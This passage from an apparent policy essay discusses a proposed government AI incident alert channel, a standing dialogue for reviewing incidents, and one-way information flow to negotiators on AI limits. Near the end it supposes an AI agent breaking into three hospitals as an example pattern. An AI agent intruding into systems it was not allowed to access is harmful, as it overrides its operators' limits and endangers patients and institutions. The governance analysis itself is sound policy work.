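With complete separation, both governments would lose much of what they could learn from the channel. Godek and Elmgren's proposed standing dialogue includes consultation and review after incidents, as well as work on shared definitions. Bessent has also presented the alert channel alongside an exchange on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times. Connecting the two subjects makes sense because a real break-in may reveal a weakness in a test that a company's own engineers missed.

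Another reason for a separate, regular dialogue is that three small incidents in different cities may have a common cause that no single warning reveals. Gomez and colleagues point to EU rules that require financial firms to group computer failures with the same root cause and assess them together. Duty officers who handle one emergency at a time would find this hard, but experts in the dialogue could compare a whole year's cases. They might also decide that a recurring fault called for stricter testing, or for a red line of the kind Triolo has suggested.

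The link between the warning channel and the talks on limits would be safest if information could move only from the channel to the talks. The channel's staff would send negotiators summaries of past incidents, but the negotiators could not suspend the channel, attach conditions to it or see a warning while an incident was still going on. If they later agreed on limits, they would write them into a separate text, and a violation of that text would not close the channel.

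Even if information passes only from the warning channel to negotiators, officials and companies may write more cautiously when they know negotiators will eventually read their reports. Delaying summaries by six months and omitting company names would reduce this problem, though there are so few frontier companies that a well-informed reader could often guess which one was involved. The delay would still make the summaries harder to exploit in a current dispute, such as one over chips, while letting negotiators notice patterns, such as the same kind of AI agent breaking into three different hospitals.
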